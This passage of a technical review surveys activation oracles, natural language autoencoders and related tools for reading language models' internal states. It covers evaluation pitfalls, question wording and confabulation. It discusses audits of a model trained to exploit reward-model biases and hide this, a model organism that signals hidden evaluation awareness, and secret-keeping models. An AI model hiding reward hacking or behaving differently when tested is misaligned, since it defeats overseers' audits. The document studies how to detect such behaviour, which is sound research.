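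A third task is less conclusive. The reported score is 59 percent, against 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The target receives a secret instruction in base64, a simple text encoding, and has learned to follow it without revealing it. Because the prompt contains the encoded secret, an oracle could in principle recover the string and decode it without learning anything from the target's own processing.

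Karvonen and colleagues also gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's as both processed a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Subtracting the activations removes most of what the shared prompt contributes. An auditing agent could usually identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from the oracle's descriptions. In some runs the agent could also question both models, so its success can't be attributed entirely to the oracle.

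### Do the two results conflict?

The findings of Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues mostly agree where their experiments are most alike. LIT was trained on a single dataset of questions about system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version of their oracle on that same dataset, and with Qwen3-8B it performed poorly on PersonaQA. Performance improved greatly when they added yes/no questions and, above all, the prediction of neighbouring text to the training. So the failure that Li and colleagues found appears to result partly from narrow training.

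Training data can't fully explain the results, because every trained oracle, including the narrow one, did about equally well on Haiku. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have stored the facts differently, or that it mattered that they trained its oracles differently. Li and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models and leave the effect of size open. Size alone can't fully explain the results either, since the open models in the reply included one with 70 billion parameters.

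How often a model needs the knowledge probably matters as well. A model that hints at a secret word or assumes a user's gender needs that information in almost every reply, whereas a model needs Mohammad Aziz's favourite drink only when someone asks about it. Oracles recover frequently needed information far more reliably, and a hidden goal that an auditor might look for is closer to that kind.

### An NLA that had learned the secret too

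Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had never learned the facts they were tested on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different setup to test whether NLAs could help uncover a hidden objective.

The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. It first learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The audited model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

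Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. They applied it to the token that opens the assistant's reply to each of nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Its explanations mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Auditing agents with access to the NLA could identify the root cause of the misbehaviour without searching training data.

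But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the Oxford documents before NLA training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA's weights had "implicit knowledge" of the documents, and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the audited model's latent knowledge. The verbalizer may have read the study from the activation, or it may have recognised a suspicious recipe and supplied the study from its own weights. In the second case, the NLA would resemble the oracle that gave censored facts more readily without activations.

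The source of the answer matters much less for the audit's main purpose than for claims about a particular moment, such as that the model was thinking about reward-model bias when it added chocolate to a recipe. An agent succeeded in the audit if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. If a copy of the model names the Oxford study, that is good evidence that the original's weights also contain knowledge of the study, whatever the activation contributed.

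Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. The mentions were most frequent at the token that opens the reply. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but not reward models, although the audited model had learned the same documents. Earlier work had also found reward-model features near the middle of the network but not at later layers. An NLA that repeated its own memories regardless of its input wouldn't show this pattern. But the pattern could still arise if only some activations contain enough of a cue to trigger those memories.

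### Testing the NLA on a clean model

The two sources could be separated with two models and two NLAs. One model is the audited one, and the other is a clean Haiku 3.5 that never saw the Oxford documents. Each serves as the starting point for one NLA, and each NLA reads both models. The letters stand for the share of explanations that mention reward-model bias:

| NLA starts from | Reads the audited model | Reads the clean model |
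|---|---|---|
| The audited model | a (the existing audit) | b |
| The clean model | c | d |

The difference a − b measures what the audited model's activations contribute, because the NLA is the same in both conditions. The difference b − d measures what the NLA's own knowledge contributes, because both NLAs read the same clean activations. If, for example, a were 40 percent, b 35 percent and d zero, most of the mentions would come from the NLA's own knowledge. If b were also zero, the audited model's activations would be necessary for the mentions.

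Running the existing NLA on the clean model would give b without new training. Both models should process identical text, including any replies that contain chocolate, so that differences in wording don't affect the result. The experimenters should check that the clean activations can still be reconstructed well from the NLA's explanations. Otherwise, b might be low only because the input is unfamiliar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

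A high c from the clean NLA would show that the activations contain the concept in a form that an NLA can read without having learned from the documents. A low c would be ambiguous, like a zero on the fantasy version of PersonaQA, because the NLA might be unable to express what it read.

Even a large gap between a and b wouldn't prove that the activation contained the study. It might contain only an intention to add chocolate, which the NLA then explains using what it learned in training. Conflicting facts would help, as they did in the shuffled version of PersonaQA. Researchers could train a second model on the same documents with the study attributed to a different university, and run the Oxford model's NLA on its activations. If the explanations named the other university, that detail must have come from the activations, whereas a mention of Oxford must have come from the NLA. Li and colleagues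 propose the same general design, which uses questions the two models would answer differently and tests whether the verbalizer's answer changes to match the target's.

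## How much does the wording of the question decide the answer?

Rewording a question can change an oracle's answer by changing what the oracle would answer from its prior or which information in the activation is relevant. When a rewording raises or lowers a score, either effect could be responsible.

### What a question gives away

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. An auditor investigating this could ask an oracle about the user in several ways:

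| Question | What the wording supplies |
|---|---|
| Does the model think the user is Russian? | A hypothesis, which the oracle can accept without having read it anywhere |
| Why does the model think the user is Russian? | A premise, so that only the reason is left to fill in |
| Does the model think the user is Russian or American? | Two options, one of which the oracle will probably pick |
| What does the model think about the user? | A topic, and the assumption that the model thinks something about it |

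Oracles get little practice at rejecting a premise. A typical training question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", presupposes something true.

### The same activations with different questions

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured the effect of wording directly. A user who wants a car washed asks Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo took 16 of those replies and gave Karvonen and colleagues' public oracle the activations from the recommendation, so the text that produced the activations contained the answer. Only the question to the oracle varied.

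| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

Someone who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the oracle couldn't read an answer the model was in the middle of writing. Jo therefore recommends testing each wording on activations known to contain the answer (a positive control), because otherwise a failure may be due to the question.

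The second question offers no options, so its improvement over the first can't come from supplied answers. The third does offer options, and Jo checked for guessing by asking the same question about activations from unrelated prompts on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. Of the oracle's 23 clear answers, 19 were "drive". At that rate, guessing would produce "walk" about 3 times in 16.

But unrelated prompts may be the wrong baseline. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, which tends to recommend walking to the car wash, so an oracle that recovered only the topic could answer "walk" from its prior. When the reply recommended driving, the oracle answered "drive" in only 3 of 6 cases, although it usually answered "drive" elsewhere.

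The same problem affects Jo's main finding. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo takes this as a sign that the target leaned towards walking from the start, and shows that nearby words don't explain the oracle's answers. But the oracle may still have recovered the car-wash question from further back and answered it itself. Testing it on activations from a similar question that Qwen3-8B reliably answers with "drive" would help settle this.

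Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' evaluation scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One example compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question is more than a rewording, because it names a motive that the oracle would otherwise have to find. The team also suggests that their training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions and answers, made the problem worse.

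Wording therefore makes methods harder to compare. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two oracle prompts for each of their secret-keeping tasks, used a separate validation set to choose the better one, and reported that prompt's score. The separate set keeps lucky results from inflating the score, but it requires known answers, so an auditor looking for an unknown secret can't tell which of two wordings works better.

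Rewording a yes/no question may change only an oracle's bias toward answering "No". Bauer and colleagues found that AUC, which this bias doesn't affect, varied much less with phrasing than accuracy did.

### Invented reasons

An oracle can answer a question that begins with "why" by giving a reason even when it has none to report. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about electronic locks, it produced a theory about a memorable brand name, in which users intentionally choose "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds.

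The researchers found such inventions harder to interpret than those of an NLA, because the oracle can build a story around the question. A reader who asks for a motive and gets one may take the answer's fit with the question as a sign of understanding. Asking again doesn't remove the problem, because the repeated question contains the same cue.

### Answers too vague to be wrong

Oracles can also answer a question without making a specific claim. Jakkli and colleagues used Claude Opus to judge 77 answers from problems in geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory, and it classified 49.4 percent of them as vague or generic.

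A vague answer is hard to refute because it fits almost everything the target might be doing. Suppose a judge would accept "the model is checking its reasoning" for 95 percent of activations taken just before a model changes course. That answer would score well for correctness but tell the reader almost nothing about any particular activation. Giving the judge the same answer with a different problem would expose this, because a generic answer fits both.

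Bauer and colleagues suspect that Pan and colleagues' training data encourages vague answers. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, so the oracle learns to answer without the relevant information. The reference answers can also be partly generic. One describes an assistant as presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry", a phrase that would suit many conversations.

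When Bauer and colleagues revised their oracle's training recipe, its score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance level. However, specific claims are easier to prove false. New conversational data at first seemed to make the oracle hallucinate more, which the researchers attribute to it making more claims that a judge could check.

### Choosing from a list

Multiple-choice questions force the oracle to pick a specific answer. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model write four-option questions about why a model was changing course. The oracle chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the words the activations came from, such as ". Wait".

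There were only 15 questions, so these scores correspond to about 10 and 7 correct answers. Even if the oracle correctly answered every question the baseline language model did, a difference of three questions would be weak evidence of an advantage. The baseline's score is also well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. A word like "Wait" gives little information about why a model is changing course, so the questions and options may have revealed some answers.

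Listing answer options can also help an oracle use information it has actually read from the activation. Suppose an activation makes the right answer 20 times more likely relative to each alternative. If an open question has 1,000 answers that were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the right one rises to only about 2 percent (20/1,019). With four equally plausible options, the same information raises it to 87 percent (20/23).

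The correct option will contain details that the oracle never read from the activations. The oracle may detect only that the model was comparing two results, but select an option that names both numbers. A correct choice shows at most that the oracle could distinguish that option from the others, so the option's wording shouldn't count as the oracle's description. To measure how much the options alone reveal the answer, a researcher could ask the oracle the same questions with activations from other problems.

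### Is an unprompted description better evidence?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If an NLA describes the user as Russian unprompted, the idea can't have come from the wording of a question.

The argument depends on how often each verbalizer makes the claim when it is false. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian in 30 percent of its descriptions when the model represents the user as Russian, and in 1 percent when it doesn't. Suppose also that an oracle answers "yes" 90 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second. If an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion, a mention from the NLA raises it to 77 percent, while a "yes" from the oracle raises it only to 20 percent. The oracle is more useful for ruling the claim out, since a "no" lowers the suspicion to about 2 percent, compared with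 7 percent when the NLA doesn't mention Russian.

To check for false alarms in the language-switching case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA mentioned the relevant language well before the model wrote in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This shows that the NLA was not listing languages at random, which is stronger evidence than the fact that it was not asked a question.

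An NLA still has cues, although they are the same for every activation. Its prompt describes it as a "meticulous AI researcher". Before the main training, it learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in response to another prompt, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say "deliberately leads the witness". They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, suggested topics such as genre and tone, and required the last item to describe the end of the text.

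The style of those summaries persists through NLA training. In the rhyming example, the last snippet began with "Final token 'rabbit'", although the final word was "it". The learned format leads an NLA to describe the end of a text whether or not the activation identifies it, much as a question about the ending would. A claim about genre or the last token is therefore weaker evidence about the activation than a claim the format doesn't prompt.

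An auditor who reads many descriptions may notice only the passages that fit a suspicion, which brings back some of the risk of a leading question. If an NLA wrongly mentions an alarming theme in 1 percent of descriptions, an auditor who reads 500 should expect about five false alarms. Deciding in advance what to count, and comparing how often it appears with how often it appears for ordinary transcripts, would reduce this risk.

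### Evaluation or deployment?

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the wording of the question in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognised that someone was testing it, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They trained the oracle on the original model, so the oracle couldn't learn what the symbol meant.

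They took activations from before the symbol appeared and asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They varied the order of the two options and whether the oracle was told to answer with one of the two words. They then calculated the logit difference, which is the log of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, instead of reading the oracle's answer.

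Using both orders makes it possible to separate a preference for a position from a preference for an answer. Let s be the logit difference in favour of "evaluation" without any effect of position, and b the advantage of being named first:

evaluation named first: d₁ = s + b

deployment named first: d₂ = s − b

The average of d₁ and d₂ is s, and half their difference is b. If d₁ is 1.5 and d₂ is −0.5, the oracle's answer changes with the order, but s is 0.5, which slightly favours "evaluation".

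The average still includes any preference for one of the words, which a researcher can correct for by subtracting the average s for control activations. "Drive" came last in Jo's question, so its frequency as an answer on unrelated prompts could be due to either the word or its position. Reversing the order would distinguish the two.

Three layers, two forms of the question and three scores (one for each order and their average) gave Donnelly and colleagues 18 ways to read the oracle. The best used the forced choice with deployment named first. These are its AUCs for predicting the symbol from the last token before the model began to reason:

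| Test set | Same model without oracle training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.431 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.196 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts with cues that suggest a test) | 0.294 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (requests with hints of a test) | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | 0.362 | 0.632 |

The medians make the benefit of oracle training look larger than it was. An AUC far below 0.5 means that a score contains information but ranks the two classes in reverse. Swapping the untrained model's two answers would turn its median of 0.362 into 0.638, slightly above the oracle's. Even without swapping, the untrained model reached 0.580 with the best of its 18 readings. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the oracle added at most a little information. The oracle's median is probably optimistic, since they chose the best reading on the same test sets.

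The question may also have offered the wrong alternatives. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the model wrote the symbol in 99.7 percent of answers. The rate fell only to 98.3 percent when the model was told that a customer was using it, but to 0.1 percent when it was told that nobody was evaluating it. As Donnelly and colleagues note, a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so an oracle that had to choose between deployment and evaluation might have no accurate answer.

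### Opposite questions and false premises

A direct negation avoids that problem. The researcher uses the same activation to ask whether the model believes it is being evaluated, then whether it believes it is *not* being evaluated. Suppose the oracle gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent on the first question and 70 percent on the second. If its tendency to say "yes" adds the same amount to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on both questions, removing that tendency lowers the first probability to 57 percent. A verbalizer that fails to register the "not" would also answer "yes" twice, so the researcher should first test the pair of questions on activations with known answers.

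For questions that ask for a reason or a detail, the researcher can see what happens when the premise is false:

1. Choose activations for which the premise is known to be false, such as those from a complete problem when the question is what information is missing.
2. Ask the question in exactly the form planned for the real investigation.
3. Count how often the verbalizer rejects the premise and how often it supplies an answer anyway.
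4. Repeat the test with activations for which the premise is true, and compare the rates.

Jakkli and colleagues ran this kind of test in their experiment with incomplete problems. When nothing was missing, the oracle followed the false premise and reported missing information 59 percent of the time. Its classification almost never changed when the same words came from an incomplete problem, so its reports provided almost no evidence that something was missing.

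The false premise has to be plausible, because a verbalizer might reject an absurd premise but still accept a reasonable suspicion that is wrong. One way to get plausible false premises is to take two activations with different known explanations and ask about both explanations for each activation. Each explanation is then true of one activation and false of the other, so a verbalizer that elaborates on whatever the question suggests will accept the premise in all four questions.

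## Does different training data make activation oracles read more?

Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles improved with more training data and with more diverse data. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an oracle reads more from the activation, because it may have become better at guessing or at phrasing answers the way a judge prefers. Bauer and colleagues changed what the training examples require of an oracle and built tests to measure the effect.

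### Solvable and targeted questions

Their recipe follows two principles. Solvability means the activation should contain the answer, because otherwise the oracle can reduce its loss only by guessing better. Targetedness means the oracle shouldn't be able to get the answer through text inversion.

Training answers should be recoverable from the activations and require more than recovering the prompt, but the original training mix often meets neither requirement. Many of Pan and colleagues' questions ask about prompt details that may not be recoverable from the activations. When they are, the oracle can answer by recovering the prompt alone. In the neighbouring-text task, the oracle predicts the next words of a web page that the target didn't write, so those words depend on the page's author and not on anything the target was planning.

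To make prediction more solvable, Bauer and colleagues replaced the web pages with the target's own chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. To make the questions more targeted, they replaced Pan and colleagues' dataset with one built in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads one of the target's chains of thought and splits it into two parts.
2. It writes a question about the second part. Its instructions require a question that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations.
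3. The oracle receives activations from the first part and learns to give the answer found in the second.

These constructed examples show the difference:

| Task | Original recipe | Revised recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Predict text | The target reads a web page about volcanoes. The oracle predicts the page's next words. | The target solves a geometry problem. The oracle predicts the next words of the solution. |
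| Answer a question | The target's prompt tells it to play a ship's cook who hates garlic. "Which ingredient does the assistant avoid?" | The target calculates that a train arrives at 14:20, then notices that it forgot a time zone. The activations come from before it notices. "What does the model correct next?" |

The revised question isn't guaranteed to meet either principle. Sonnet isn't given the activations, so it can only estimate what they contain. If the target hadn't begun to detect its mistake by the split, the example trains the oracle to guess, just as the old questions did. The oracle could also recover the train problem from the activations, check the arithmetic and find the missing time zone. Because it started as a copy of the target, it is well suited to continuing the target's reasoning from the recovered text alone.

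### How much the scores improved

Bauer and colleagues trained each version on 50 million tokens and compared them on AObench, their suite of eleven tests. A score of 0 means chance-level performance.

| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with the target's own text instead of web pages | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions instead of Pan and colleagues' | 0.310 |
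| All changes combined | 0.435 |

The combined recipe also gives the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, instead of one layer at a time as in the original, so each token of the target's text takes up five placeholders and training takes longer. Using layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the score by 0.025, and using all five layers raised it by about 0.05.

The conference abstract of Bauer and colleagues describes multi-layer input as a negative result because it reduced the training loss without substantially improving the evaluations. The two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis. If both gains are relative to layer 18, half of the improvement came from choosing a better layer, and using five layers instead of one added only 0.025.

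The other change doubles the strength of the injection:

u′ = u + 2‖u‖ · h / ‖h‖

The stronger signal barely affected the overall score but raised the hallucination score, where higher is better, from 79 to 85 percent. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models normally spread their attention over many tokens, so a stronger signal helps the oracle give enough weight to the few that carry activations. They call the gains in capability marginal in the preprint, and describe the improvements in hallucination and vagueness as "modest but significant" in the conference abstract.

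### What the hallucination score measures

The hallucination score is an average of four tests:

- **Not obviously wrong.** A judge checks whether the answer contains specific details that the context of the activation doesn't support.
- **Problem domain.** This measures how often the oracle gets the subject completely wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, for example, the target was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the original oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".
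- **Missing information.** The target works on a puzzle that lacks a key fact, without recognising the gap, and the oracle has to identify it.
- **Hidden number.** The oracle has to name the numbers in an equation from the activations of that equation.

Bauer and colleagues report that the score rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. The score combines different tests, so this doesn't mean that 84.6 percent of answers are free of invention. The baseline is also unclear, because they report the rise "after accounting for" the early increase in hallucinations under the new questions. If 68.8 percent is the score after that increase, the gain over the original oracle is smaller than 15.8 points.

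Better text inversion could raise scores on three of the four tests. The subject of a problem and the numbers in an equation are both in the text, and an oracle that recovers the text well is less likely to contradict it. The number test is easier than the earlier arithmetic experiment, in which the oracle had to predict an answer the target hadn't written. A higher hallucination score is therefore good evidence that the oracle makes up less about the text, but weak evidence that it reads anything else about the target's state.

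### More reading or more specific answers?

Another AObench test, activation sensitivity, addresses this more directly but is not part of the hallucination score. It gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in two different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relies on its prior, or recovers only those tokens, should give the same answer both times. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test, which is the best evidence that their training reduces reliance on the prior.

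More specific answers could produce some of the same improvement. A vague oracle might say the target is checking its work in both contexts, while a more specific one might invent a different detail each time and so appear more sensitive without having read more. Even a real difference between the answers could come from recovering earlier text, which differs between the two contexts.

The new oracle probably reads somewhat more, because specificity alone wouldn't help it name the right subject or numbers. But we don't know how much of the gain goes beyond better text recovery, and in the tentative early run a text-only model did about as well as the oracle. Shuffling both oracles' activations on the same questions would show whether the new one depends on them more for its correct answers. If it had only become more specific, its shuffle gap would be no larger than the old one's.

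### Attempts that didn't work

Bauer and colleagues also tried to reward dependence on the activation directly. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. One part of the score was a swap test, which checked whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. Other parts rewarded specific answers and penalised obviously wrong ones. The oracle improved on some evaluations and got worse on others. In a separate attempt, they trained the oracle on pairs of better and worse answers, but it often gave much the same output every time. They attribute both problems largely to the judge, a language model that couldn't reliably tell good oracle answers from bad ones.

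Training on narrow tasks was more stable, but the oracles consistently matched simple linear probes trained for the same tasks and never significantly exceeded them. So an oracle can learn to extract a particular piece of information when its training rewards doing so, but the flexibility of a language model gave it no measurable advantage on these tasks.

### Separating reading from answering

Zhao and colleagues instead split the task between two models. The verbalizer reconstructs the source text from one activation without being given a question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. After ordinary training, they sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the verbalizer to prefer those that preserved the meaning, the details, and the names and numbers.

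They tested this method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, a kind of text outside its training data. These are the results for the patient's name:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Three verbalizers trained to answer questions | 1–9% | 87–99% |
| Reconstruction, before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| Reconstruction, after preference training | 3% | 10% |
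| Answering model with no text at all | 0% | 0% |

The last row suggests that the large drop in invented names came from using a separate answering model, which doesn't make up a name if the text doesn't contain one. A verbalizer that has learned to answer every question can still make one up. The drop didn't come from reading more names or from the preference training, which slightly increased the inventions.

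The method did identify the key clinical finding more often, in 12 percent of summaries compared with at most 4 percent for the question-answering verbalizers. But its answers depend on text inversion by design, so it offers little help in finding what a model knows beyond its input.

### Training the target to be readable

All these methods leave the target model unchanged, so they can't recover information that its activations don't contain. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes the target instead. The method, called RECAP, starts with a choice of content that should remain readable, such as whether each of 64 words occurred in the recent text. During the target's training, a simple linear classifier tries to predict this content from the activations at one layer. The target's weights θ and the classifier's weights φ then change together to minimise

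L_LM(θ) + w · L_φ(h(θ), y)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the classifier's loss on the correct labels y, and w weights the second term. Because h depends on θ, the second term trains the target to keep the chosen content easy to read. Dingeto tested the result with new probes, since the original classifier and the target could have adapted to each other.

In a synthetic setting with known facts, new probes recovered all the chosen content, and a newly trained NLA described it almost perfectly. The results were weaker with Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters:

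| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe, for 64 chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the words stated by the NLA that had occurred | 6% | 44–46% |
| Share of the words that had occurred and that the NLA stated | 7% | 29% |

The NLA was trained the same way in both cases, so its greater accuracy came from the change in the target. This suggests that some confabulation happens because the activation doesn't hold the information in a form the verbalizer can use. Still, more than half of the words the NLA stated were false. At a similar rate of recovery, a probe on the same activations was right about 80 percent of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements brought the NLA up to the probe's accuracy.

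Dingeto therefore treats the probe as the more reliable source and uses it to check the verbalizer. The probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 when the target had ordinary training.

With 64 words, the target's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.010 nats per token, too little to distinguish from zero. That is about a 1 percent rise in perplexity, the effective number of options a model chooses between for each token. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token, a 15 to 22 percent rise in perplexity. The content also becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in place or are reintroduced at intervals.

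The greatest limitation for auditing is that the developer has to choose the content in advance. Dingeto found no benefit for words outside the chosen set, so the method wouldn't make an unexpected hidden goal easier to read. The method also shows only that the target stores the information. Altering the activations at the layer the probe reads barely changed the target's behaviour, so the target may make little use of that information. The experiments used NLAs, and whether activation oracles would benefit similarly is untested.

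### Teaching an oracle to admit uncertainty

A verbalizer that can't read an activation could at least decline to answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* proposes training oracles to be calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Dingeto also names calibrated abstention as a goal for verbalizers. No published experiment has shown that such training works for activation oracles.

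There is some evidence that an oracle has the necessary information. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied four oracles on the secret-word task, three existing ones and one they trained with the usual recipe. None had been trained for calibration. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles gave numbers that were almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.40 and 0.53. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time.

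Torrielli and colleagues then asked the oracle the same question with five possible answers, from "very low" to "very high", and measured the probability of each. The most likely answer was nearly always "very high", but its probability distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.81. Calibration training might therefore only need to teach the oracle to express a signal it already has.

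One way to do this would be to give an oracle 1 point for a right answer, subtract c points for a wrong one and give 0 for "I can't tell". If the oracle is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 75 percent. Unlike the original loss, this scheme makes abstaining worthwhile, and it only requires checking the answer, not knowing what the activation contains.

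Training an oracle to abstain wouldn't necessarily make it read more from the activations. Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. If it learns to abstain on 50 of the 60 it got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 40 to 80 percent, but it still gets only 40 right. A study of abstention training would have to report the number of right answers as well as the percentage, so that readers could tell whether the oracle had learned to read more or had only become more cautious.

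## Does training for reconstruction prevent confabulation?

An activation oracle is trained on reference answers and can learn to guess them. An NLA needs reference texts only at the start of training. After that, the verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor can recover the activation from the explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the post that announced the method, describes it as one that "does speak for itself", unlike older tools, whose output trained researchers have to interpret. But readers can take the explanations at face value only if true statements are rewarded more than false ones.

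### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off ordinary texts at random points and recorded the target model's activation h at the last token of each. In the first training stage, called the warm start, the verbalizer learned to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summary s of each text from h. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, learned to produce h from s.

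The warm start typically brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation and h̄ is the average activation. Reinforcement learning then repeated three steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector ĥ(z), and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖².
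3. Training adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make explanations with a small error more likely and those with a large error less likely.

The verbalizer's objective, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define it, has two parts:

−ln ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² − β · D_KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

The first part grows as the error shrinks. The second is a penalty, with strength β, that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. This stage raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

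The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled even as FVE rose. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't require the text to be meaningful or true.

### Should false claims cost reward?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that further training might be expected to reduce confabulation, but they didn't observe this. The expectation is reasonable because false claims can make the reconstruction worse. If a text is about Korean history and the explanation mentions a recipe, the reconstructor will produce a vector closer to those of recipes, and the error will grow. False claims also take up space in an explanation of limited length. When the researchers deleted individual claims from finished explanations, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the results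 were noisy for individual passages.

The reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so it learns whatever the verbalizer's words happen to indicate. The argument depends on these being the words' ordinary meanings, but they need not be. If a verbalizer wrote "Germany" for every text about France and "France" for every text about Germany, the reconstructor would learn to produce the activations of texts about France from the word "Germany", and its error could be as low as if both words were right.

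The same holds for any one-to-one swap σ of texts. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever it would have written z, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, the reconstruction error doesn't change. Only the warm start and the drift penalty favour using words such as "Germany" with their ordinary meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the text's meaning, not its exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect the swapped countries, because a French translation of "Germany" still refers to the wrong country, and the reconstructor could still use it.

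A false claim can also earn reward by being nearly right. NLA training scales every activation to length 1, so the error is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the true and reconstructed vectors. Suppose an activation identifies a Korean king only roughly. With no name in the explanation, c might be 0.80 and the error 0.40. Naming a wrong king from the right century might raise c to 0.85 and cut the error to 0.30, while naming the right king would cut it to 0.20. A verbalizer that can't identify the king would then earn more reward for naming a wrong one from the right century than for giving no name.

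This works only if which wrong name the verbalizer chooses depends on the activation. A name picked at random carries no information about the activation, so a well-trained reconstructor would ignore it.

Some evidence suggests that false details carry information. In the deletion test, false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had explanations rewritten to remove contradictions, and FVE fell substantially. They expected this drop because the rewriting removes information. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of that information may have been in false claims.

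In a preliminary experiment with an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, replacing the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. Yet a judge model had found that the source text didn't support about 90 percent of the specific claims. The result doesn't contradict the deletion test, because a replacement name can mislead the reconstructor, while a deletion only removes information.

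### False claims during training

Three studies tracked false claims over the course of reinforcement learning, each with its own measure.

| Study | Measure | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude models | Verifiably false claims about the input text | Substantial rate, roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues, three open models | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Up by as much as 11 percentage points |
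| A study of NLA initialisation, Qwen2.5-7B | Average truth score, with partial credit | Down from 21% to 7.6% |

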